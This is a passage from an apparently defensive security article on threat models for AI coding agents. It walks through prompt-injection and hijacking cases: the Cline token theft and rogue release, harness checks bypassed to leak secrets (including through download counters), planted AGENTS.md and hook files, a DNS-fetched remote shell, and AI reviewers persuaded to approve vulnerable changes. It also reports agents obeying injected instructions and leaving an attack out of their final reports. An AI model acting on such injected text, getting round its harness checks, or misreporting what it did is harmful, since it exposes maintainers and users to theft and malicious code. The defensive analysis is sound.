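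All three vendors paid Guan a bounty, but as of April none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that automated scanners won't flag a flaw that has no CVE. Guan told Lyons that he knew of users whose workflows were locked to a vulnerable version. A maintainer who uses one of these agents therefore has to check the installed version by hand.

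Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations, which don't show that criminals had used the method. GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests from forks unless the project changes that setting, so a stranger's pull request title would not expose the Anthropic key in every repository that used the tool. Newer models are also harder to fool. When Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal the job token through pull request descriptions and issues, all three Claude models they tested refused, although two of them disclosed it when the request was in a configuration file.

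Guan and the Johns Hopkins team then searched for the same weakness more widely. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their program, which works out how an outsider's text can reach an agent, tests which tools the agent can use, and rewrites its attack until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. They collected 112,568 GitHub workflows and found 4,174 that the program could hijack. All nine GitHub examples that the paper describes individually led to credential theft. The program attacked private copies of the projects, with made-up secrets in them, so the total of 4,174 shows how common the weak designs were but not how many of the real projects had anything valuable to steal.

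The study also helps explain why GitHub's three protections failed together. Fendley and colleagues found the same gaps elsewhere: permitted commands that could achieve the same results as forbidden ones, filters that protected only the programs an agent started, and sandboxes that isolated files but left comments open. They recommend controlling who can start the agent, which credentials it holds and where its output can go, all together. To detect successful thefts, their scoring program decoded the agent's output from several common encodings and compared the result with the planted secrets. A project that knows its own secrets could improve its secret scanner by adding the same check before publishing an agent's output, though an attacker could choose a less common encoding.

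### When theft is only a means

Most attackers steal credentials to get at something else. A model API key is the nearest to an exception, because the thief can use the model at the owner's expense. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes attackers who used stolen developer credentials to take more secrets, compromise workflows and target software supply chains (the packages and tools that other projects depend on). A threat model for those projects that listed only "credential theft" would have left out most of the damage.

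Fendley and colleagues do treat credential theft as a goal. That suits a testing program, which can check whether a planted secret got out but can't know what a criminal would do with it. A maintainer has to decide which problem to fix first, so the threat model should follow each credential to the harm it makes possible. For the triage agent, the entries might look like this:

| Stolen credential | What the attacker does next | Goal | Same goal without theft |
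|---|---|---|---|
| Job token that can only edit issues | Closes or relabels reports | Disrupt the issue tracker | Steer the agent |
| Job token that can push code | Pushes to a branch without protection | Change the project's code | Steer the agent, if its tools can push |
| Publish token | Releases a new version | Reach everyone who installs the package | Steer the agent, if it can run the publishing command |
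| Model API key | Uses the model | Free use of the model | Give the agent extra work |

The last column helps a maintainer avoid overstating what a fix does. Moving the job token into a proxy prevents its theft, but an attacker can still disrupt the tracker by steering the agent. Disrupting the tracker therefore stays in the threat model as a goal, with one fewer way to achieve it.

The ranking should also count each harm only once. If "publish token stolen" and "malicious release" appear as separate threats, the same bad release takes up two places. It is clearer to list the malicious release as the goal and the theft beneath it as one route. A token that serves several goals can appear under each, so a maintainer can see how many problems removing it would reduce.

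An attacker can use some credentials to get others. Someone who steals a personal access token with write access may be able to edit a workflow so that it reveals the publish token, then release a malicious version. The threat model should follow such a chain until it reaches an outcome that harms someone. If nobody knows a credential's scope, it is safest to assume the widest scope its issuer allows until somebody checks. Each entry should name the person who can revoke the credential, because the maintainer who discovers a theft may not control the cloud account or package registry that issued it.

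## Getting malicious code merged or released

Stealing a publish token is the most direct way to get malicious code to a project's users. An attacker can also get an agent to write the code, change a workflow, or approve a change the attacker wrote. A threat model needs a separate entry for each route, because a protection that blocks one may not stop another.

Projects mostly rely on branch rules, human review and signed provenance. Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of which commit and workflow run produced a release. Users can check it to confirm that the release came from the project's own build process.

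| Route | Branch rules | Human review | Signed provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes malicious code | Hold it back until someone approves it | Works if the reviewer spots the problem | No help, since the project really did build the release |
| The agent changes a workflow | Protect the main branch, but a workflow may run from a side branch | Can come too late | Little help, since a tampered build can carry a valid signature |
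| The agent approves or overlooks someone else's change | Weaker if the agent's approval counts | Works if a human still reads the code | No help |
| The attacker publishes with a stolen token | No help, since nobody merges anything | No help | Exposes the release, but blocks it only if the registry or installer insists on a signature |

### Getting the agent to write it

An attacker could try to get a security hole into a project indirectly, through a configuration file that discourages safety checks. In October 2026, *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* tested whether this works.

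The researchers wrote two malicious files for each of 12 kinds of weakness, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. One recommended leaving out defensive checks as good engineering practice, and the other demanded it. Neither used the word "security". The researchers then gave 36 tasks to three agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In each task, the agent had to fill in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project, once with neither file and once with each. The result counted as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to crash the flawed code.

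The malicious files changed the share of secure results by between -8 and +6 percentage points, or three tasks at most. In four of the six comparisons, the code was secure more often with the malicious file than without it. In 30 of the 204 pairs of results on the same task, only one result was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written with the malicious file, which is about what chance would produce.

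This doesn't show that such files are harmless. Each agent did each task only once per condition, and the researchers say they can't distinguish a difference of fewer than six tasks from chance. With 36 tasks, they could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. A very large effect looks unlikely for these agents and files, particularly since the malicious file was the only guidance in the project, which favoured the attacker.

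A human reviewer can't rely on the agent to mention the file. Claude Code named it in about two thirds of its final messages, and in one case warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. The OpenCode agents mostly named it only in their reasoning, which a developer may never open. In 18 sessions, the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it named the file in the final message in only four of them. In three of the 18, the agent wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file.

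Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower request. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, they report that injected instructions got agents to replace a legitimate outside package with one the attacker controls, with high success rates across several models and agents. One possible reason is that swapping a package takes one concrete step, while general advice against safety checks has to influence many small decisions. Their attacks may also have been better tuned, because they used a program that kept rewriting the instructions based on how the agents behaved.

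A threat model should list these two outcomes separately because they call for different checks. A script can compare a project's packages against an approved list, but finding a missing safety check takes security tests or a careful reader. The package check also has to happen before installation, because some packages run code as soon as someone installs them. An agent that installs one to try out its change may run the attacker's code before any reviewer sees the pull request.

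### Getting the agent to change a workflow

Security researcher Adnan Khan found a way to run a malicious workflow without anyone merging it. He used a since-fixed flaw that let a stranger edit an issue after a maintainer had assigned it to Copilot's coding agent. He kept the issue's request for a harmless feature and added a request for a workflow to check incoming pull requests. Copilot wrote both and pushed them to a branch in the project's own repository. Workflows on such a branch, unlike those from forks, can normally use the project's secrets.

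GitHub required approval for workflow runs that Copilot triggered but not for those that other people triggered, so the attacker could start the new workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. The workflow then ran with the repository's secrets and a job token with full write access. The maintainer only assigned a reasonable-looking issue, and rules protecting the main branch didn't prevent the attack because the attacker didn't need to merge anything into it.

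GitHub blocked that trigger within two days of Khan's report in May 2025. Since December 2025, GitHub has run only the main branch's version of workflows that use this trigger. A second flaw that Khan reported was still present when he tested it that month, and he withheld its details.

Copilot may still write a malicious workflow if someone asks for one. A developer has to approve the workflow before it runs, but Khan expects developers who approve such runs all day to get tired and automate the approvals. Administrators can also turn off the approval requirement.

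Khan contrasts this with Dependabot, GitHub's older tool for updating packages. Workflows that Dependabot triggers get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets. If Copilot's workflows ran under the same limits, a careless approval would do much less damage.

### Getting the agent to approve it

An AI reviewer judges a change by its title and description as well as its code, and the submitter writes all three. Microsoft (2026) notes that such a tool can also read comments. An attacker can use the title, description, comments or a configuration file to instruct or persuade the reviewer.

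Malicious instructions can look like ordinary project policy. Many projects have good reasons to tell a reviewer to ignore generated files or leave formatting to another tool. An attacker might similarly tell the reviewer to skip the folder containing the malicious change, or claim that another system already checks for a certain weakness. The reviewer then reports honestly on what it checked but doesn't mention the malicious change.

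*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a campaign by a GitHub account that called itself an autonomous AI security researcher. In February 2026, the account targeted a live project that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reviewer. One pull request replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with a file that told Claude to commit an unauthorized change and post a false approval. Another presented similar instructions as review guidelines. The project's workflow loaded the attacker's file both times, but Claude recognized both attempts, refused, and warned the maintainers.

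The project had also limited Claude to a few commands for reading and commenting, so Claude couldn't have made the commit even if it had complied. It could still have posted the false approval, because a reviewer has to be able to comment. A comment doesn't count toward a branch's required approvals, but a busy maintainer might rely on it anyway.

Claude recommended adding CLAUDE.md to CODEOWNERS, a file in which a project names the people who must review changes to particular files. That would help keep a malicious version off the main branch, but it wouldn't stop a reviewing agent from loading the contributor's version before the merge, which is what happened here. To prevent that, the workflow has to load the file from the main branch.

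Isbarov and colleagues also tested manipulated reviews, but Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion most closely in *When AI Agrees Too Much*. They first gave six models 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files, varying only how the prompt described the code. When the prompt said a file was free of a particular flaw, GPT-4o-mini reported problems in 3.6% of the vulnerable files, down from 97.2% with a neutral prompt. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%.

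The drop for GPT-4o-mini is less informative than it looks, because with a neutral prompt the model also reported problems in about 97% of the repaired files. Some of those files did contain other bugs, but flagging a vulnerable file didn't necessarily mean the model had found the vulnerability. The reassuring prompt mostly changed how often the model flagged any file, from nearly always to almost never.

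Their second experiment is more useful for a threat model. They took 33 vulnerabilities that 20 real projects had fixed, and proposed undoing each fix in a private copy of the project. Claude Code or CodeRabbit, whichever the project used, reviewed the change. With a neutral description, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. Assurances that the code was correct or that an expert had written it didn't help, and sometimes backfired. But when they tailored each description to the change and revised it after each rejection, they eventually got 32 of the 33 approved.

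Each attempt cost less than $2. An attacker can make these attempts in private, and the project's own reviewer sees only the final version. When the successful changes were resubmitted, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The Claude models dated from 2025, so current ones may be less likely to approve such changes.

A simple defence is to hide the description, commit message and code comments from the reviewer, which restored detection in every affected case. But a reviewer who doesn't know what a change is for will probably misjudge some legitimate changes. A project could run a security review without these texts and an ordinary review with them.

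A well-framed malicious change can get past human reviewers too. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a University of Minnesota experiment in which deliberately flawed patches partly got through the Linux kernel's review. Requiring human approval is still worthwhile, because the attacker then has to fool a second reader and can't test the attack on a copy of that person first.

### Publishing without review: the Cline incident

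An attacker with the right token can push code to a repository without anyone's approval. During the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker stole a personal access token from a workflow in Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to Sharma, the attacker used the token to push a commit to the repository without a pull request nineteen minutes after the workflow ran. A suspicious file later appeared in Trivy's extension on a marketplace for code editors. The workflow that leaked the token was an ordinary automated check that didn't use an AI agent.

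The Cline incident probably started with an agent. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) and Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describe the incident in detail and largely agree on the technical facts.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that started Claude whenever someone opened an issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. Claude could run shell commands, and the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt. The job token looked safe because it could read the code and write to issues but couldn't push changes.

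Khan soon noticed the weakness. On 1 January 2026, he reported it through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but got nothing back except a ticket number. The attack he had reported went like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a package, and the package runs the stranger's code on the runner. Claude complied every time Khan tested this on his own copy of the repository.
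2. The code fills the project's shared cache until GitHub deletes the legitimate entries, then stores malicious files under the names that the nightly release job will look for.
3. The nightly job loads those files and runs the attacker's code.
4. That job holds the publish tokens for two extension marketplaces and for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and the attacker's code sends them out.

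A change at GitHub had recently made this easier. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared an overfull cache only once every 24 hours. It then began deleting entries immediately, so an attacker could finish in minutes, which increased Cline's exposure even though Cline hadn't changed anything.

Anyone who stole Cline's tokens for nightly builds could also publish production releases, skipping the maintainer's approval that Cline told Khan those releases required. The tokens worked for both because the extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, not to a particular extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

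Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the workflow and began rotating its credentials (replacing them and revoking the old ones). It rotated the marketplace tokens correctly, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline's staff then checked npm's token page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page.

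The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously and claimed to hold npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline that still worked (OpenVSX is one of the two marketplaces). Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit of past releases had found nothing unauthorized. The audit was apparently right, but it couldn't show whether the old token still worked, as trying to use the token would have.

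At 3:26 AM Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The attacker had changed nothing from the previous version except to add an instruction to install OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, roughly eight hours after its release. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts downloads at about 4,000.

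npm accepted version 2.3.0 of Cline even though it had no signed provenance record. Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from an approved GitHub workflow and labels them with such a record. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that Cline had not switched off the older method of publishing with a long-lived token. StepSecurity, the security company that published Likhith's report, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication because it lacked a provenance record and came from a different account than earlier releases.

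Users' tools could offer similar protection by refusing a new version that lacks the provenance that earlier versions had. Plate points out that nobody can check this by hand for the hundreds or thousands of packages a project uses indirectly. Likhith recommends waiting before adopting any new release, and a two-day delay would have avoided this one.

Provenance would have been much less useful if the attacker had tampered with the nightly build instead of stealing its tokens, because the malicious version would have come from the expected workflow with a valid record. Cline's later changes cover both possibilities. It no longer uses caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, it publishes to npm only through the approved workflow with short-lived credentials, and it tests whether revoked tokens have stopped working.

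The official advisory rates the incident's severity as low, and Plate compares it to a prank, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start it. But Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly, given how much of a machine it can control once it runs. A threat model should focus on what the token made possible. Its holder could have published any code under Cline's name, in a package downloaded more than 400,000 times in the preceding month.

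### Who attacked Cline

The available accounts don't establish who published version 2.3.0. In the most detailed investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's article appeared. An account named glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", had opened the issue, and its injected title was copied from Khan's tests.

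Khan had run those tests on a public copy of Cline's repository. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying that he didn't test on Cline's own repository, and that someone else found his work and used it against the company. Khan had also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that his own cache-poisoning tool can leave behind.

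All this fits together, but nobody has confirmed every step. Bargury couldn't recover the scripts the attacker used, because the account had deleted them. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but acknowledged that he didn't know. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done through the workflow, but gives no direct evidence that this attacker did it.

The person who stole the tokens may also not be the one who published the release. Bargury's report attributes both the theft and the release to glthub-actions with high confidence, but his research log, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leaves open whether a third party obtained the tokens and published it. Nobody has publicly identified the anonymous emailer. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow.

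The motive is just as unclear. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, partly because the same account had just attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker's aims were unknown. A harmless payload could fit a demonstration, a prank or a trial run. The case is good evidence that the weakness was real and that someone misused a valid token, but poor evidence of what criminals want from coding agents.

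### Following access to where it leads

Judged by its job token, Cline's triage agent was nearly harmless. It could read public code and edit issues, so a threat model that looked only at those permissions would have ranked it near the bottom. But each thing an attacker could gain from it opened something else:

| What the attacker has | What it opens | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of an issue title | Claude's shell | Letting only trusted users start the agent, or removing the shell |
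| A shell on the runner | The shared cache | GitHub's cache restriction from June 2026 |
| Malicious files in the cache | The nightly release job | A release job that doesn't use the cache |
| Code running in the release job | Tokens for production releases | Separate packages and tokens for nightly builds |
| The npm token | An official release | Revoking the right token, or disabling token publishing |

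Fixing the problem in any one row would have interrupted this attack. The top row is the best place to start, because an attacker with a shell may find other paths that don't involve the cache.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes another path, which began with a triage agent that could only read the code. Anthropic's example triage workflow let anyone start Claude, and its job token could edit issues. An attacker who stole that token could wait for a trusted user to open an issue asking Claude for help, then change the text before a second workflow read it. The second workflow trusted the issue because of who had opened it, and it could obtain a token with write access to the whole repository. An attacker could therefore use permission to edit issues, which seemed useful mainly for vandalism, to change the code.

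Anthropic has fixed this, partly by making the second workflow ignore issues and comments edited after it starts. RyotaK also found a related flaw that could have let an attacker alter the software that connects Claude to GitHub workflows. Every project that used the altered version would then have run the attacker's code, even if its own workflows were set up carefully.

In both cases, the attacker used something one job could write and another job would read. A maintainer can search for such connections by listing every place the agent can write, including caches, issues, side branches and saved build files, then checking which other jobs read from each place and what credentials those jobs hold. If one of those jobs can publish, the threat model should include a malicious release as a possible result of hijacking the agent, even if the agent's own token can only read the code.

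## Taking over the agent's session or its later runs

A maintainer can revoke a stolen token, but revocation helps much less against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent gets new credentials whenever it needs them. Security researchers often call this kind of control "hijacking", but they use the word for at least four different attacks.

### Four meanings of session hijacking

A coding agent's session is one continuous run, with its context, tools and credentials. An attacker can take it over without stealing a token, unlike in web session hijacking, where the attacker steals the token that a website uses to recognize a logged-in user.

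| What the attacker does | What it adds to a copied credential | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Redirects the current run to a side task | Live use of the agent's tools | When the run ends |
| Opens a remote shell on the agent's machine | The developer's identity, on a laptop | When the connection closes, unless the attacker has installed a backdoor |
| Steals the token that identifies a session | Little, since the token is itself a credential | When the token expires or someone revokes it |
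| Plants instructions for later runs | New credentials with each run | When someone removes every copy |

The hidden request for GitHub stars was a mild case of redirection. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) describes a worse one, in which Codex, running unattended, followed an attacker's instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before starting on the user's request. A redirected agent can use even the credentials that a proxy keeps off the machine, but only while the model follows the attacker's instructions.

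With a remote shell, the attacker can run commands from another computer and no longer needs the model. On a runner, the attacker has the job's secrets and network access until the job ends. On a developer's laptop, the attacker acts as the developer from the developer's usual computer, so a service that checks for logins from unfamiliar locations may not detect the intrusion.

Researchers at Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for its customers, wrote a CLAUDE.md meant to steal Claude Code's login token by sending the agent's traffic to their own server. It leaked the token in about half of their tests, according to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. The token's value depends on what the account can do. If the developer has connected GitHub to the vendor's hosted agent, a thief might be able to start sessions there.

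Changing credentials is least effective against planted instructions. A job token from an earlier run is worthless, but an attacker whose instructions are still in the project can make the next run use or reveal its new token. Replacing the model provider's key has the same weakness, since the next run receives the new key.

Like credential theft, all four are usually routes to another goal, such as a malicious release.

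### The Novee Security findings

In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security demonstrated attacks on agents in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. An account with no privileges in the repository could start an attack by opening an issue, according to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026). Meged used the default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame customers for misconfiguring the agents, as Witts (2026) notes in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

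Meged found a similar mistake in all three. One part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that mark while doing something more powerful than the first part had allowed for.

Claude Code's GitHub workflow had three such flaws, and Meged found each one after Anthropic fixed the previous one. The harness ran 23 checks on shell commands, but they treated one git option as harmless text when git used it as the location of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the shell, Meged stole secrets with read commands that the harness approved automatically. Meged eventually got secrets out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, presumably by making the agent download particular files so that the counts spelled out the secret. A defender who had blocked every comment and commit would have missed this, because a download looks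 like reading.

Meged read secrets from the program that starts Gemini CLI's commands, using the gap that Isbarov and colleagues also found. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended.

The Codex finding concerns persistence. OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same working folder, the second time with more privileges. An attacker who hijacked the first pass could make it write instructions into AGENTS.md. The second pass would then load that file as trusted project guidance, although no maintainer had written or approved the instructions.

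It is less clear how long the instructions lasted. Witts describes two passes sharing a workspace, while Security Arsenal says the attack could hijack "the next scheduled agent run", which suggests a longer gap. OpenAI's fix fits Witts's account better because it split the workflow into isolated jobs, which would make little difference if the file had been saved somewhere that later workflows also read. On a temporary runner, the planted file would have disappeared with the machine. The attacker's main gain was therefore the second pass's extra privileges, which a file could provide even if it lasted only a few minutes.

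All three vendors have patched the flaws, and OpenAI has documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. But OpenAI's change to its own workflow doesn't fix other people's, and Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports the researchers' warning that organizations with similar multi-pass workflows may still be vulnerable. Underhill advises against sharing writable folders between agent runs and recommends treating any file a workflow generates as untrusted until it has been checked. A maintainer can follow this advice by starting the second pass from a fresh copy of the main branch and accepting only a narrow result from the first pass, such as a label from a fixed list.

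### Instructions that last for weeks

A developer's laptop keeps its files between sessions, so planted instructions can last much longer there. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a passage near the end contained instructions for Codex to install a known malicious package and add a tool server (a small program that Codex starts at launch) to its own settings. Those settings apply in every folder on the computer, so the attacker's program would have started with every later Codex session. Forever's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

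Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save such a file to Downloads without a click, and David reports that the news site BleepingComputer confirmed this for Chrome, Edge and Firefox. The developer still has to start an agent in that folder. In Forever's tests, the malware or a harmless stand-in for it ran in more than 90% of attempts. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked Forever's figures and that the company's report also advertises its product. It adds that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md, so one planted file can now reach both agents.

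Packages can also leave instructions behind. NVIDIA simulated a malicious package that writes an AGENTS.md file during the build, and Codex then treats that file as trusted. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions three real packages that installed hooks for Claude Code, which are commands the harness runs at set moments. These hooks ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. Uninstalling the package may not remove its hooks. CoderLegion's *I Handed Claude Code the Keys* describes a worm whose hooks stayed on disk after the developer removed the package and cleared the package manager's cache.

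An agent can also carry the attacker's instructions to other projects. In a demonstration described in *How to Secure Coding Agents*, the security company HiddenLayer disguised the instructions as a required licence notice, which coding agents could be made to copy into every repository they modified. Cleaning up the original project would then leave copies in the others.

### A remote shell from a clean-looking repository

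In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, showed in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* how an attacker could get a remote shell through a repository that contains no malicious command. In their demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. Claude reads the setup notes and installs the listed packages. One package fails with an error message that gives the command for initializing it, and Claude runs that command, as many programmers would.

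The command starts a script, which looks up a text record in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Many legitimate programs use such records, for example to configure email. The attacker's record contains an encoded command. The script decodes and runs it, and the developer's machine connects to the attacker's. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* says the developer sees only a message such as "Environment ready".

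Reading the repository wouldn't reveal the attack, because the attacker's command isn't there. The attacker can also change the DNS record at any time, so a project that was harmless when tested may be harmful a day later. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* quotes the researchers' explanation of why security tools would miss the attack. Each part looks normal by itself: a DNS lookup to a code scanner, a name being resolved to a network monitor, and a setup step to the agent.

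This attack depends very little on AI. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same script, and criminals were hiding malware in installers long before coding agents existed. But an agent reads the error and fixes it within seconds, so the developer may never learn that anything went wrong. Requiring approval for each command wouldn't necessarily help, since the initialization command looks harmless. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers turn on automatic approval and give agents the same full permissions they have themselves.

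Once the shell is open, the attacker can reach everything the developer's account can. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists source code, cloud keys, GitHub tokens, SSH keys and browser sessions. A browser session, unlike an API key, may let the attacker into a website without a password or a second login step.

0DIN wants agents to inspect what a command will actually run. That would help with simple scripts, but an agent would have to trace this one to a DNS record, and the record could change between the inspection and the run. Limiting outgoing connections is more dependable because the shell has to reach the attacker's machine. Tom's Hardware thinks a company with very tight network controls could catch the attack, but that most developers don't work in such an environment.

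### Folder trust that carries over to later changes

0DIN's victim opens a stranger's project. The security company Mindgard studied what happens when a developer returns to a project they approved long ago.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ask whether the user trusts a folder the first time they open it. If the user agrees, the agent loads the project's settings, which can name tool servers and other programs for it to start. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that the agents remembered this answer and didn't ask again when the folder's settings changed. An attacker could therefore change the program behind an approved tool server while keeping the server's name. The next time the developer pulled the latest code and started the agent, the new program would run without a prompt. Mindgard found nine other routes in Claude Code that relied on the same missing check.

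Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and none of them treated it as a security flaw. Anthropic replied that trusting a project means trusting its contents from then on, and that users should rely on code review. OpenAI also said the user had already trusted the repository, and worried that people who see too many prompts will approve them without reading them. Google said the behaviour was intended.

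A developer might trust a project in January, when three people can push to it. A contractor joins in July. In September, someone steals the contractor's GitHub token and changes one line of the tool settings, and in October the developer starts the agent. By the vendors' reasoning, the developer agreed to the changed settings in January, before the contractor joined. The trust prompt doesn't explain that trust covers later changes, and few people would guess it.

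Code review might catch the change if the project requires it and the reviewer knows what that line does. Mindgard doubts that a reviewer would notice one changed word in a pull request with forty files. Review can also come too late, because trust applies to the folder and so presumably covers an unmerged branch that the developer opens there to review.

The vendors have a good argument that Mindgard mostly passes over. Anyone who can push to the project can also change its tests or build scripts, which the developer will probably run soon anyway, and a new prompt about tool settings wouldn't stop that. But developers who run the tests know they are running the project's code, while they probably don't expect to run anything when they open an agent to ask a question.

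OpenAI's worry about too many prompts seems weak at first, because tool settings rarely change and, as Mindgard notes, VS Code already asks again when they do. Cursor, another coding tool, fixed a very similar flaw within 13 days in 2025. Mindgard proposes that the agent store a hash of the settings, a short fingerprint that changes when they do. If the hash no longer matches, the agent would show the user what changed and who changed it, then ask for approval again.

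By August 2026, Codex was doing this for hooks. Datadog Security Labs found that it hashed each hook's definition and wouldn't run a new or changed hook until the user had reviewed it. But it didn't apply this second review to tool servers, so a malicious project could use a tool server instead. The hash also covered only the definition, so an attacker could edit the script that the hook runs without triggering a review. Mindgard's proposal covers such scripts. Many of them load other project files, though, and OpenAI's objection is much stronger if the hash covers those files too, because ordinary work will then trigger constant prompts.

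Datadog found a route that doesn't involve an obvious setting. A Claude Code project could change where the computer looks for programs. Claude Code runs git as it starts, so the project could supply its own program called git, which ran before the user typed anything. The fake git then passed the request to the real one, so everything appeared normal.

Code review can't catch settings that aren't part of any commit. Git keeps some of its settings in a hidden folder. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that such settings could make seven agents run an attacker's commands. Four had no fix when the article appeared in September. Cloning a project with git doesn't copy these settings. According to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*, the victim has to receive the whole folder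 as files, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive.

A threat model has to describe what the software does, although whether this behavior is a flaw or the user's responsibility matters for bug bounties. It should assume that anyone who can push to a trusted project can run code on the machine of each developer who opens it with an agent, unless the installed version prompts the developer again for every kind of change. For unfamiliar projects, Datadog Security Labs recommends a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

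### Finding a hijacked session

The agent's transcript is the first place to look for signs that a run was redirected. If a developer asked for a bug fix and the agent read SSH keys, something is wrong. The order of events can also help, as in Waizman's example, where the agent carried out the planted instructions before starting on the user's request.

The transcript may show very little of the other attacks. It would record 0DIN's initialization command but not what the script fetched. Tool servers and hooks can run without any response from the model, so they may not appear in the transcript.

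Investigators therefore need records from the machine itself. Datadog's researchers suggest watching for git, Python or a shell that the agent starts from inside the project folder, especially before the user's first prompt. Any one of these can be harmless, so they recommend combining several details, such as which program started which, from where and when. In 0DIN's case, the suspicious sequence would be a setup script that looks up a DNS text record, followed by a shell that stays connected to an unknown server. The records should go to another machine, because an attacker with the developer's permissions may be able to edit local ones.

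The signs of a stolen login token are an unfamiliar device in the provider's login history, if the provider offers one, or a changed server address in the agent's settings. Planted instructions are easiest to find by comparing the agent's files with a known good copy. That comparison has to include the settings in the developer's home folder, because a check of the repository alone would have missed the change that Forever's attacker tried to make there.

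### Why stopping the agent may not be enough

Closing the agent stops a redirected run, but it may leave other things in place:

| What remains | When it takes effect again | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor on a laptop | Whenever the attacker connects | Rebuilding the machine |
| Changed settings in the home folder | Next session, in any folder | Restoring the settings |
| Hook or configuration file in a project | Next session in that project | Restoring the file on every branch and in every copy |
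| Malicious issue, side branch or cache entry | Next workflow that reads it | Deleting it |
| Stolen login token | Next time the attacker uses it | Revoking the token |

The team should revoke old credentials at once, but it is safer to issue new ones only after pausing every agent that might load the planted instructions and then cleaning or rebuilding the machines. If the team puts new credentials on a machine that still has the instructions, the next session may leak them too.

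The triage agent is easier to clean up because GitHub discards its runner when the job ends, along with any shell or changed settings on it. But the malicious issue is still open, and if a new comment can trigger the workflow, the attacker can restart the attack just by posting one.

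## Copying private code, destroying data and running up costs

Each time an attacker restarts the triage agent with a new comment, the project pays for another run, and some attackers might only want to run up these costs. Lists of attacker goals that focus on credentials and malicious code tend to omit this goal, along with copying private code and destroying data. An attacker can pursue all three without making the agent reveal a token or change the project's code.

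### A bridge between private and public repositories

A company might keep its product's code in a private repository and a small library in a public one. Strangers can open issues about the library but can't see the product's code. The company might let the agent that answers those issues read both repositories so that it can give better answers. A stranger could then ask about the private code, and the agent could post the answer in public.

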